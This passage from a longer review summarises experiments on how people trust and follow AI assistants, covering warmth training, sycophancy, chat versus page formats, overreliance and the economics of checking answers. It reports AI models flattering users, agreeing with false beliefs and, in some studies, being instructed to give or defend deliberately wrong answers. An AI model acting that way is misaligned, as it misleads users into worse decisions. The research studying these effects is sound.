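In the flood experiment, the assistant's arguments stayed the same whatever its tone. But training a model to sound warmer may also change what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), using five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content. They then trained the five models further on the rewritten replies.

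The researchers compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the study uses the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models will answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing an "interesting response" and agree with the claim.

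The gap depended on what else the user wrote with the question. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It was only 5.2 points higher when the user expressed admiration for the model.

To check whether any extra training of this kind would have damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Apart from the smallest one, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without the extra training, had similar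 but weaker and less consistent effects.

All five models are now old, and AI companies use more elaborate training, which may preserve accuracy better. Messages that combine sadness, a factual question and a false belief may also be rare. But the study shows how a friendly tone could lead to worse decisions even if it didn't make people more trusting. If people follow a warm assistant about as often as a neutral one, as they did in the flood experiment, and the warm one is wrong more often, they will follow more wrong answers.

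### Flattery

Agreeing with a user's false belief is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. Sycophancy is harder to recognise in personal advice, because there is often no fact to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Their 2025 preprint also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models' answers contradicted that judgement in 51% of cases on average.

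To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Half got a model that took their side about as often as commercial models do, and the other half got one that didn't. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger, at about two points and one and a half points respectively, when 804 other people read about an invented conflict and a single AI reply. Agreement had these effects whether the reply sounded human or machine-like.

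Participants rated the flattering model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The advice they trusted more also left people less willing to repair their relationships, perhaps partly because it was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The experiments measured only what people intended to do, so some may have apologised later anyway. They also compared a flattering assistant with one that didn't take the user's side, so they don't show how people would have felt if they hadn't talked to anyone. But the preference for flattery creates a problem for developers, who often train models on users' ratings. If users rate agreement highly, this training will produce more of it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

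## Does the same information seem more believable in a conversation?

When developers make an assistant warmer or more flattering, the content of its answers often changes too. To isolate the effect of the conversational format, researchers show different people the same text as a chat, a spoken answer or an ordinary page, and ask how believable it is. Higher ratings do no harm if the text is correct. A loss of discernment, where false statements gain more credibility than true ones, is more worrying.

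### A typing chatbot, a voice assistant and an encyclopedia page

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with predictions registered in advance, on a total of 1,222 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 556 people were given short answers to six questions, on subjects such as appendicitis, the sinking of the Titanic and what to do on meeting a wolf. One group read the answers on what looked like Wikipedia pages, another watched screen recordings in which ChatGPT seemed to type them, and a third watched videos of Alexa speaking them.

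Three of the answers were accurate, and the other three contained two to four errors each. Some of the errors were contradictions that people could spot without knowing the subject. For instance, the flawed answer about the wolf contained the correct advice to make loud noises, but the reason given was that this helps a person go unnoticed. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. The second experiment, with 666 people, used four of the six questions.

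Anderl and colleagues found in both experiments that answers seemed more credible to people when Alexa spoke them than when they appeared on an encyclopedia page. Typed answers also seemed more credible than the page. They seemed less credible than the spoken answers in the first experiment and about equally credible in the second. The format mattered less in the second experiment, where it accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, down from 11% in the first.

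Discernment between accurate and flawed answers changed as follows:

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant and encyclopedia page | lower with voice (p < 0.001) | lower with voice (p = 0.008) |
| Voice assistant and typing chatbot | lower with voice (p = 0.02) | no clear difference (p = 0.665) |
| Typing chatbot and encyclopedia page | no clear difference (p = 0.212) | lower with the chatbot (p = 0.029) |

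The evidence that people are worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate information when they listen to a voice assistant is therefore fairly solid, but the evidence about text-based chatbots comes from the second experiment alone. The paper's abstract claims that people detect errors better in static text than with either agent, which is more than the first experiment supports.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, since a small but real difference will reach statistical significance in some samples and not in others. Anderl and colleagues had also predicted the second result from what they saw in the first. The change of questions probably didn't produce the second result. One of the two questions they dropped asked how many bones the human body has. People who got the answer from Alexa or ChatGPT had rated the flawed version slightly higher than the accurate one,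 so removing this question should have made discernment with the agents look better. The odd result for this question shows how much a single topic can matter when an experiment has only six.

In the second experiment, half of the participants saw the real product names and designs, and the other half saw generic versions. Branding had no detectable effect on credibility (p = 0.973) or on the differences between the formats (p = 0.911), so the reputations of ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia can't explain the results. People could still recognise a generic encyclopedia as an encyclopedia, but that should have made the page more credible. When Anderl and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted each kind of source in general, they rated encyclopedias highest, even though they found the encyclopedia's individual answers the least credible.

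### How much does social presence explain?

After the last answer, participants rated social presence. In the first experiment, it averaged 2.49 on a seven-point scale for the encyclopedia page, 3.41 for Alexa and 3.72 for ChatGPT, and the second experiment gave similar figures. People who reported more social presence also found the answers more credible. In both experiments, a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor, linked part of the conversational agents' credibility advantage to social presence.

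But social presence can't be the whole explanation. It was no higher for Alexa than for ChatGPT, yet people found Alexa more credible in the first experiment. The agents' advantage over the page also hardly shrank after accounting for social presence, enjoyment and ease of processing. Anderl and colleagues suggest that these factors cancelled each other out. The agents' answers were harder to process overall, mainly because of the spoken ones, and this should have lowered their credibility. That difficulty also counts against ease of processing as the reason people believed the agents.

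Anderl and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis only suggests causes, because they didn't vary social presence separately from the format. Someone who has just rated six answers as credible may, for that reason, be more inclined to say that an intelligent being seemed to give them.

### False health claims in an article, a chat and a forum

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) compared how credible people found the same health claims in three formats. The 405 participants, mostly young women, each read four short texts in Polish, with all four presented as online articles, as conversations with ChatGPT or as forum posts, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5. The two true claims, according to a fact-checking service, were that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections and that soaking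 the feet in warm water can help bring down a fever. The two false claims were that urine therapy works and that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication.

| Format | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

(The gaps come from unrounded averages.)

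The format clearly affected how believable the false claims seemed, but had no detectable effect on the true ones. Compared with the article, false claims seemed more believable by a little under half a standard deviation in the ChatGPT conversation and by about three quarters of one in the forum. If Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero had looked only at the average over all four texts, they would have found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the article.

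Experience with language models didn't seem to help. Among the people who saw the ChatGPT version, frequent users of such models rated the false claims about the same as people who rarely used them.

Even in the forum, the average rating for the false claims was just below 3, the neutral point of the scale. The conversational formats made people less sure that the claims were false but did not, on average, convince them that the claims were true. Participants also didn't have to make any decisions, and someone who gives the claim about blood pressure a 3 in a survey may still ask a doctor before stopping their tablets.

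### Why the forum matters

In this experiment, false claims scored highest in the forum, where no AI appeared. If people had believed false claims more because a machine made them, perhaps because they see machines as objective, those claims should have scored no higher in the forum than in the article. Both the forum thread and the chat present a question and an answer, so the conversational format is a more likely cause than AI itself. This would fit Grice's account, in which people in a conversation assume that the others are cooperating.

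However, the three formats also looked different. The article had a photograph and buttons for sharing it. The forum had voting buttons and a username that suggested the writer was a health expert, while the ChatGPT version had no pictures. Readers may have believed the forum post because they thought an expert wrote it, rather than because it was part of a conversation. The article's design may also have made them more skeptical, if it reminded them of websites that spread health myths. In that case, the article made false claims less believable, rather than the conversations making them more believable. Testing a plain page of text and a forum post under a neutral username would have helped to separate these explanations.

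Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, avoided part of this problem by keeping the source the same while changing the format. They gave 1,059 people in Germany accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a chatbot called ChatAI or from a human scientist on a service called Science Chat. Half of the participants saw the information appear bit by bit, like a live chat with typing indicators, and the other half saw it all at once under headings.

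People found the information more credible from the scientist (5.38 on a seven-point scale) than from the chatbot (4.96). Greussing and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a machine would seem less biased than a person. The live format made both sources seem more objective and the information more credible, although the researchers had expected it to make the source seem less objective by making a machine seem more human. They suggest that a quick reply may seem honest because it leaves the speaker little time to invent something misleading.

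This strengthens the case that the format matters whether or not the source is an AI. It also gives some reason to think that moving dots in a chat window can affect how people judge an answer, although the experiment didn't separate the effect of the dots from that of the gradually appearing text and missing headings. Because all the information was correct, the experiment couldn't test whether people would become worse at spotting errors.

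### An experiment in which the interface made no difference

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 people four short encyclopedia-style texts, for example about Canada and the Academy Awards. One group saw the texts in still images of ChatGPT, another in images of Wikipedia and a third in images of plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three groups, and competence ratings were nearly identical.

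Half of the texts came from ChatGPT and half from Wikipedia. Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging, but no more competent or trustworthy. This is further evidence that being easy to read does not by itself make text more believable.

Anderl and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference between interfaces in Huschens and colleagues' study to its still images, which make a chat seem less like a conversation than a video of typing does. This can't be the only reason, because Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images and did find a difference, though only for false claims. Huschens and colleagues had checked their texts and found no major mistakes, which may explain their result better. If readers have nothing to object to, a format that makes them less critical won't change their ratings much.

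Small conversational cues don't reliably raise credibility either. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), people rated a system's information as more accurate when the system called itself "I", but only in one of the contexts tested.

### Voices and robots

In Anderl's experiments, a voice assistant, Alexa, had the clearest effect. Co-author Sonja Utz gives two reasons why people believe voice assistants. A humanlike voice creates social presence, and speech is harder to process than text because listeners can't go back over a sentence to check it for contradictions. The second reason fits the results better, since Alexa produced no more social presence than the text chatbot did.

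Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a different result in *Trust by Interface*. Sixteen people looked for answers to health questions, such as what causes memory loss, using a text chat, an Amazon Echo speaker and a homemade talking robot, all running on GPT-4. Each person used all three, with three questions on each, and could ask follow-up questions. After every task, they rated their trust in the information on a questionnaire that covered credibility, usefulness and readability.

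People trusted information from the text chat more than information from the robot (p = 0.024). Trust in the speaker didn't differ significantly from trust in either. The paper's abstract reports more trust in text than in both other interfaces, but the difference was significant only for the robot. Even that result is uncertain because the study had 16 people and made three comparisons. The robot couldn't move its body, and its voice may not have suited its appearance, so people might react differently to a better robot.

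In interviews, participants explained that they were used to text from search engines, health websites and messaging apps. Text also let them reread an answer, compare it with an earlier one and decide what to ask next. Some would happily use a speaker for everyday questions but preferred text for health, where mistakes matter more.

The conflict with Anderl and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Sun and colleagues didn't test a static page, so the relevant comparison is between the voice assistant and the typing chatbot. Anderl's first experiment found that people believed the voice assistant more, but the second, like Sun and colleagues, found no significant difference in credibility between the two.

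Several differences in design could explain the rest. Anderl and colleagues planted errors in the answers. If spoken answers seemed more credible because listeners easily miss errors, that advantage would disappear when the answers have none. Sun and colleagues didn't check GPT-4's answers, but it probably got most of these simple health questions right. Their participants also tried all three interfaces and could compare them, so general opinions about speech and text may have influenced their ratings more. Anderl's participants tried only one format, and the general trust they expressed didn't match their ratings of particular answers. Finally, answers scored higher on Sun and colleagues' questionnaire if they were readable, and a long spoken list is hard to follow.

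The ability to reread may therefore raise trust and still help people find mistakes. Sun's participants liked text because they could check it, and Anderl's participants judged accuracy better when they read a page than when they listened. A designer who measured only trust in a spoken answer would miss the effect on finding mistakes.

### Watching a conversation and taking part in one

Apart from Sun's participants, the people in these experiments watched or read someone else's conversation. Anderl and colleagues think a real conversation would affect credibility more, because users would feel more strongly that somebody was there. That is plausible, but users could also question a doubtful answer. Someone who asked why a wolf shouldn't notice all that noise might discover the mistake.

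People seem to enjoy taking part. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, presented the same five arguments for recycling or public transport in an essay, a live chatbot and a text-based game. Participants rated the chatbot highest, and it made the topic seem more important to them. But they were poor judges of how much they had learned. People who played the game rated their learning lower than essay readers did, yet scored higher on a quiz the next day.

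Live conversation hasn't clearly been more persuasive than text, either. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 people in Israel for their views on five policy questions, such as whether to tax fatty foods. Participants then either read paragraphs written by a person or a GPT-4-based bot, or chatted with one of them on Telegram. People changed 18.4% of their answers after reading the bot's paragraphs and 19.2% after chatting with it. The figures for human partners were 21.2% and 23.6%, and none of the differences was significant. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The arguments also varied from one conversation to the next, so it wasn't a strict test of format.

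*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested corrections after a chatbot had made a mistake. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more expert if it corrected itself. The groups were small, with 102 people in total, but the chatbot's average ratings were almost identical whether a web page or a second chatbot supplied the correction.

The largest live comparison took place just before the 2024 American presidential election. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested refutations of election fraud rumours written by a language model. Before reading articles that spread these false rumours, 5,432 registered voters received either the refutations or unrelated material, as an article or through a chatbot. The refutations lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on an eleven-point scale, and the article worked about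 as well as the chatbot. However, only 624 people were in the article groups, so the study could have missed a small difference between the formats.

This result suggests that a page of text may correct a rumour nearly as well as a chatbot, which is reassuring for anyone with a small budget. It is also consistent with the Polish experiment, in which conversation did not make true claims more believable. But the material was accurate in both formats, so voters who talked to the chatbot had no planted errors to catch.

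## Do people follow wrong answers more often when an assistant gives them directly?

Credibility ratings show what people think of an answer, but not whether they would act on it. Researchers test this by giving people a task with a correct answer, having an assistant get it wrong, and recording what people do next. A search engine returns a list of pages from which the user has to find and combine the facts, while an assistant can give the conclusion directly. This saves the user work, but they might have noticed a mistake while doing some of it.

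### Choosing a car

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 online workers imagined running a delivery service and chose between two SUVs five times. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length when the rear seats were folded down. Some participants used a search engine that returned links, and the others used a tool running on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences and did the arithmetic.

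The experiment took place in spring 2023 with a tool that couldn't hold a conversation. If someone mentioned an earlier question, it replied that it couldn't refer back. The experiment therefore compared links with direct answers, without any effect of turn-taking or memory.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
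| Right choices, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, last task | 93% | 47% |

The researchers picked the last task because GPT-3.5 tended to fail it. It involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the tool often gave the cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier car look smaller. Of the 51 people who used the tool, the 27 who got a wrong answer all chose the wrong car, and the 24 who got a right answer all chose the right one.

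Whether people got the right answer depended largely on how they happened to word the question. Among those who asked only once, most of the 23 with a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while the seven with a right answer had tended to rephrase it. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate figures. But according to Spatharioti and colleagues, nobody who got a wrong answer then refined the question or asked about a single car or measurement. Users of the tool also rated its results as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's, so they probably didn't notice the error. In a follow-up experiment, coloured warnings led more people to ask again, which suggests that the earlier users could have checked but saw no reason to.

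These results don't prove that people are more gullible when an answer is direct. The search engine's users didn't receive the same wrong answer, so the 46-point gap reflects both the tool's mistake and people's failure to catch it. If the top search result had mixed up the two cargo figures, some of those users would have chosen the wrong car too.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

A better test gives people help from the same faulty model, with and without its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) did this with people checking factual claims about which the model was unsure. Some saw only the evidence the model had found, while other forms of help could include its verdict. With the evidence alone, people were right 79.3% of the time when the model's verdict was correct, compared with a baseline of 71.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the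 same as the baseline of 61.5%. This was the only form of help that was useful when the model was right and harmless when it was wrong. The forms that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, and they brought no overall gain.

This is fairly direct evidence that a ready-made conclusion makes people more likely to repeat a machine's mistake. However, copying a wrong answer does not always lower accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's output raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, they adopted its answer more often than not, but their accuracy didn't fall, presumably because many of them would have got these hard questions wrong anyway.

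### Explanations in a dashboard and in a chat

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, all 306 participants received direct recommendations, and only the explanation varied. Each participant judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right about seven. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore the reasons for it, using the dashboard, the scripted chat or the chat that ran on GPT-4.

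The table shows how often people switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance).

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct final decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
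| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer. Most of the drop already appeared with the dashboard, which involved no conversation but reduced the share of right answers people kept from 57% to 29%. The further difference between the dashboard and the scripted chat may be chance. A fifth group, whose scripted chat steered them back to their own reasons, kept 26%. Only the language-model chat was significantly worse than the dashboard, but it also wrote its own explanations and accepted any question, so the fluent text may have had more effect than the turn-taking. He and colleagues had not included the language-model group in the plan they registered before the experiment.

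People in the language-model and dashboard groups both switched to the system's answer 57% of the times they disagreed with it, but the language-model group switched more often when the system was wrong. These averages are rough because the system made only three mistakes.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.059). People given explanations followed more wrong advice, but most of the groups that got them also seem to have followed more right advice, and the two effects largely cancelled out. The language-model group took almost three times as long as the group with advice alone and was about as accurate.

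The paper's results are weaker than its abstract, which reports that the conversational interface gave people a better understanding of the system and more trust in it than the dashboard did. The interfaces made no significant difference to how well people felt they understood the system. When participants named the three facts that mattered most for a decision, the language-model group matched the system's own ranking significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. Only one of the three trust scales showed an effect, and the significant difference there was between having explanations and having none.

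He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand something better than they do. The experiment didn't test this directly, but the language-model group's poor understanding of what influenced the system's output fits the idea.

### When people can look for themselves

Participants in these experiments had few ways to check the advice, but people outside the laboratory can usually consult another source. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) let people check an assistant's answers against the source. In three rounds, 917 people answered questions about news videos on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some had only the videos, which lasted up to about four minutes. Others also had a chat assistant that ran on Gemini 3 Flash and could process the videos. For some of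 these people, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, but the researchers had instructed it to give plausible wrong answers in the third.

The assistant's effect was largest for people who hadn't watched the relevant part of a video. With the longer videos, these people got about 50% of their answers right without an assistant, 85% with a helpful one and roughly 20% with a deceptive one. People who had watched the relevant part did much better with the deceptive assistant, scoring only five to nine points below those who had no assistant. But participants chose whether to watch, so this group may have been more careful.

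Some people became suspicious. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video for 8% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 16% when it was deceptive. For long videos, the share rose from 10% to 14%. But average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. Møller and colleagues point out that two rounds of good answers had given people a reason to trust the assistant, so the results don't show how they would treat one that was deceptive from the start.

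### Who checks, and does it help?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, who also ran the flood-barrier experiment, studied how people check a chatbot's answers on the open web in *The Decision to Verify* (2026). They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a Google search and could visit any other site, while a browser extension recorded the addresses.

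Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and sixty-three never did. People who said they trusted chatbots checked less. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked (p = 0.92).

Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate, either. The chatbot's accuracy mattered far more. The odds of choosing correctly were about eight times higher when its answer was right. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. The advantage may therefore come from differences between the people rather than from using the tools.

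This is weaker evidence against checking than it seems, because most everyday facts are easier to check than the ones tested. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, the chatbot said that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins were first, but the later elephant study became more famous, and several websites repeat the mistake, so someone who searched for confirmation could easily find it.

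The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have done better by searching alone. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues that made this comparison using medical questions. Web searches reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with access to the AI still scored lower than people without it.

People may also rarely check answers when there is no button for it. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people described how they had looked for information, and the ChatGPT users' accounts included only seven instances of checking ChatGPT's accuracy. In four of these, they compared the answer with what they already knew. In three more accounts, people expressed doubts and an intention to check but didn't mention doing so. Some people may have checked without writing it down.

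### A warm chatbot with a wrong answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, half of the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same facts but began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.03). But the warm group's accuracy on these questions was not significantly lower (p = 0.35). Each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one.

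Warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers, a result Yazan and colleagues stress, but the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). A simpler reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. In the flood experiment, warmth had no detectable effect on decisions, so the evidence that a friendly tone by itself increases reliance is weak.

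### What overreliance looks like on a screen

Counting wrong answers shows that people relied too much on the assistant, but not how it happened. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, mostly students, as they used a chatbot to rank survival equipment for the moon or a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as false ticket prices, and told it to defend them. They then grouped similar stretches of activity and compared these groups with the number of errors that ended up in people's work.

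In the trip-planning task, people who relied too much on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. More careful users pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task page first. One described starting with "a rough outline in my mind".

In the ranking task, overreliant users returned to the chat for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Careful users read the reply and then ranked the items themselves. In the summary task, overreliant users moved around the page in large jumps and pasted long passages near the end, while careful users edited particular sentences. Some people paused for a long time, then typed and deleted parts of a question, but still accepted the wrong answer, so doubt doesn't always lead people to check.

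Such signs could help detect overreliance in ordinary use, where people don't record their own answer before asking. But they are only correlations, and some come from very few people, such as the hesitation pattern, which is based on nine. Liu and colleagues also started with 154 groups of similar activity and linked 18 of them to high or low overreliance, though they tested the groups on separate data. Participants had to use the chatbot and had too little time to finish comfortably without it, which may have encouraged copying. Someone who knows the subject may also paste a paragraph quickly because they can see it is right.

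### Comparisons that end in a draw

Several experiments have found that people do about as well with chat as with search. In one by Kaiser and colleagues, summarised by Yazan and colleagues, people used either ChatGPT or Google to find the best of several options. ChatGPT's users visited fewer websites and did about as well. In another, by Liang and colleagues, people tried 24 tasks with Bing's chat and its ordinary search. They preferred the chat and felt more successful with it, but performed equally well with both. Møller and colleagues cite two studies of political knowledge, by Taylor and Richey and by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people learned about as much from chatbots as from Google.

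These ties are compatible with overreliance. If an assistant is usually right, its users gain a little on most questions and lose a lot on a few. In the car experiment, the language model's users were three points more accurate on the easy tasks and 46 points less accurate on the hard one. At those rates, the two groups would be equally accurate overall if about 6% of the tasks were like the hard one, although the three-point advantage could be chance. In an experiment by Si and colleagues, also described by Yazan and colleagues, people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but they did worse on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong.

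Chat isn't always faster, either. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looking for a live event to attend searched longer and were less satisfied when they used chat alone than when they used ordinary filters, partly because some kept asking for new suggestions. The events they chose with chat were worth $24.97 to them on average, compared with $27.93 with filters and $30.44 with both. People may recognise what they like in a concert only when they see the options, whereas the car task had a single formula that users could paste into the tool.

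### When it makes sense not to check

Some reliance that looks careless may be reasonable. Suppose it takes 2 minutes to check an answer, and acting on a wrong one costs 60 minutes. If q is the share of answers that are wrong, skipping the check costs an average of 60 × q minutes. Checking therefore pays only when

60 × q > 2, or q > 2/60, which is about 3.3%.

Checking 100 answers takes a person 200 minutes and avoids a loss of 60 minutes if 1% of the answers are wrong, or 600 minutes if 10% are. This assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks find only half of the errors, the error rate at which checking breaks even doubles from 3.3% to 6.7%.

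People can also check an answer partially. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats more thorough checks as more demanding, since a quick look catches obvious errors but others require a recalculation or an expert. Even a two-second look is useful if the user notices that a total is ten times too large.

The same reasoning affects how we should interpret the experiments. The car-buyers received $4 for finishing, so a wrong choice apparently lost them no money. Yazan and colleagues paid 10p for each right answer, on top of about £12.50 an hour. At that rate, 10p is 29 seconds' pay, so a longer check wasn't worth the money even if it was certain to correct a mistake. Yet 82 people checked every question, which suggests that habit or conscientiousness mattered more than the money. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical model of how much time AI saves, cites experiments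 from 2023 in which people did weigh the effort of checking against what was at stake.

### Can users judge the error rate?

This defence of reliance depends on users knowing q. *Counting the Bandages* calculates what happens when they underestimate it. In the example above, someone who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value won't start checking until the true rate reaches 33%. At a true rate of 20%, this person saves 2 minutes per answer by not checking and loses an average of 12 to errors. They see the saving immediately, but the loss may come weeks later or fall on someone else, so they may keep believing that the assistant saves time.

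Users learn slowly from experience how reliable a tool is. The tool in the car experiment was largely reliable on the first four tasks, but a tool that was wrong half the time would still get four in a row right about once in 16 attempts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3.3%, a user would need about 90 answers of the same kind, all checked and all correct. *Counting the Bandages* likewise makes checking a condition of autonomy.

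The assistant's own confidence is only a partial substitute. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. Their confidence also fell too little as questions became harder, so it was least useful on hard questions, where people most needed a warning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a model's own confidence scores were a much better guide to the accuracy of its answers than the judgments of people who read its explanations. These people often overestimated how reliable the answers were.

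*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people rated an AI system as less accurate after it made an error on an easy task than after it made one on a hard task. This is sensible if the same tasks are hard for the system and for people. But a language model can fail at a task that looks trivial and succeed at one that looks very difficult, so an obvious error may discourage people from using a system that would answer their next question correctly.

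### Turning down right answers

Relying too little on advice also lowers accuracy. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to tell truth from lies with advice from a model that was right about 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, and would have reached about 89% by always following the advice. In the loan experiment, the system judged 70% of the applications correctly, and no group of participants averaged more than 67%. Even participants who accepted most of its wrong advice would have made slightly better decisions overall by accepting all of its advice.

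Yazan and colleagues similarly found that people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its wrong answers more often, but also rejected its right ones much more often, and were slightly less accurate overall. The researchers asked about difficulty after each answer, so some participants may have called a question hard for the chatbot because they had just disagreed with it.

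Always following the AI would have raised average performance in these tasks, but people would also have accepted every one of its errors. A bank that reviews thousands of similar loans may find that acceptable, but a higher average does little for a patient whose one question gets a wrong answer. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI tend to do well together when the people are better than the AI, but that people tend to make the results worse when the AI is better.

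### What more accurate models change

Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like those in the car experiment. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that language models had recently failed, but newer models could answer most of them, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves. Møller and colleagues had to instruct Gemini 3 Flash to give wrong answers. These experiments show what people do when an assistant is wrong, but not how often assistants are wrong in ordinary use.

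People can rely on assistants more uncritically than before and still make fewer mistakes if the assistants are wrong less often. Someone who follows half of the wrong answers from an assistant that errs 20% of the time will act on ten wrong answers in every hundred answers, while someone who follows 90% of the wrong answers from an assistant that errs 2% of the time will act on fewer than two.

Better accuracy also changes which checks are worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, a 2-minute check is worthwhile only if a mistake would do more harm than losing 200 minutes. That rules out checking most recipes and film recommendations, but not a drug dose or a contract clause. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, argues that the effort of checking matters more than the error rate in deciding whether a tool is worth using. A tool that copies figures from a form is useful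 even if someone reviews everything, because comparing two numbers is quick. If checking a judgement takes nearly as long as making it, the tool saves little time.

The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, such as a few abnormal cells among many blood samples. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this to AI and argues that checking very accurate output can cost more than checking mediocre output. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI improves.

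People may also use a better assistant more often, which could increase the total number of errors even if each decision is more reliable. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency will make 50% more harmful approvals.

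## Do people who ask an assistant lose knowledge or skill, or come to need it?

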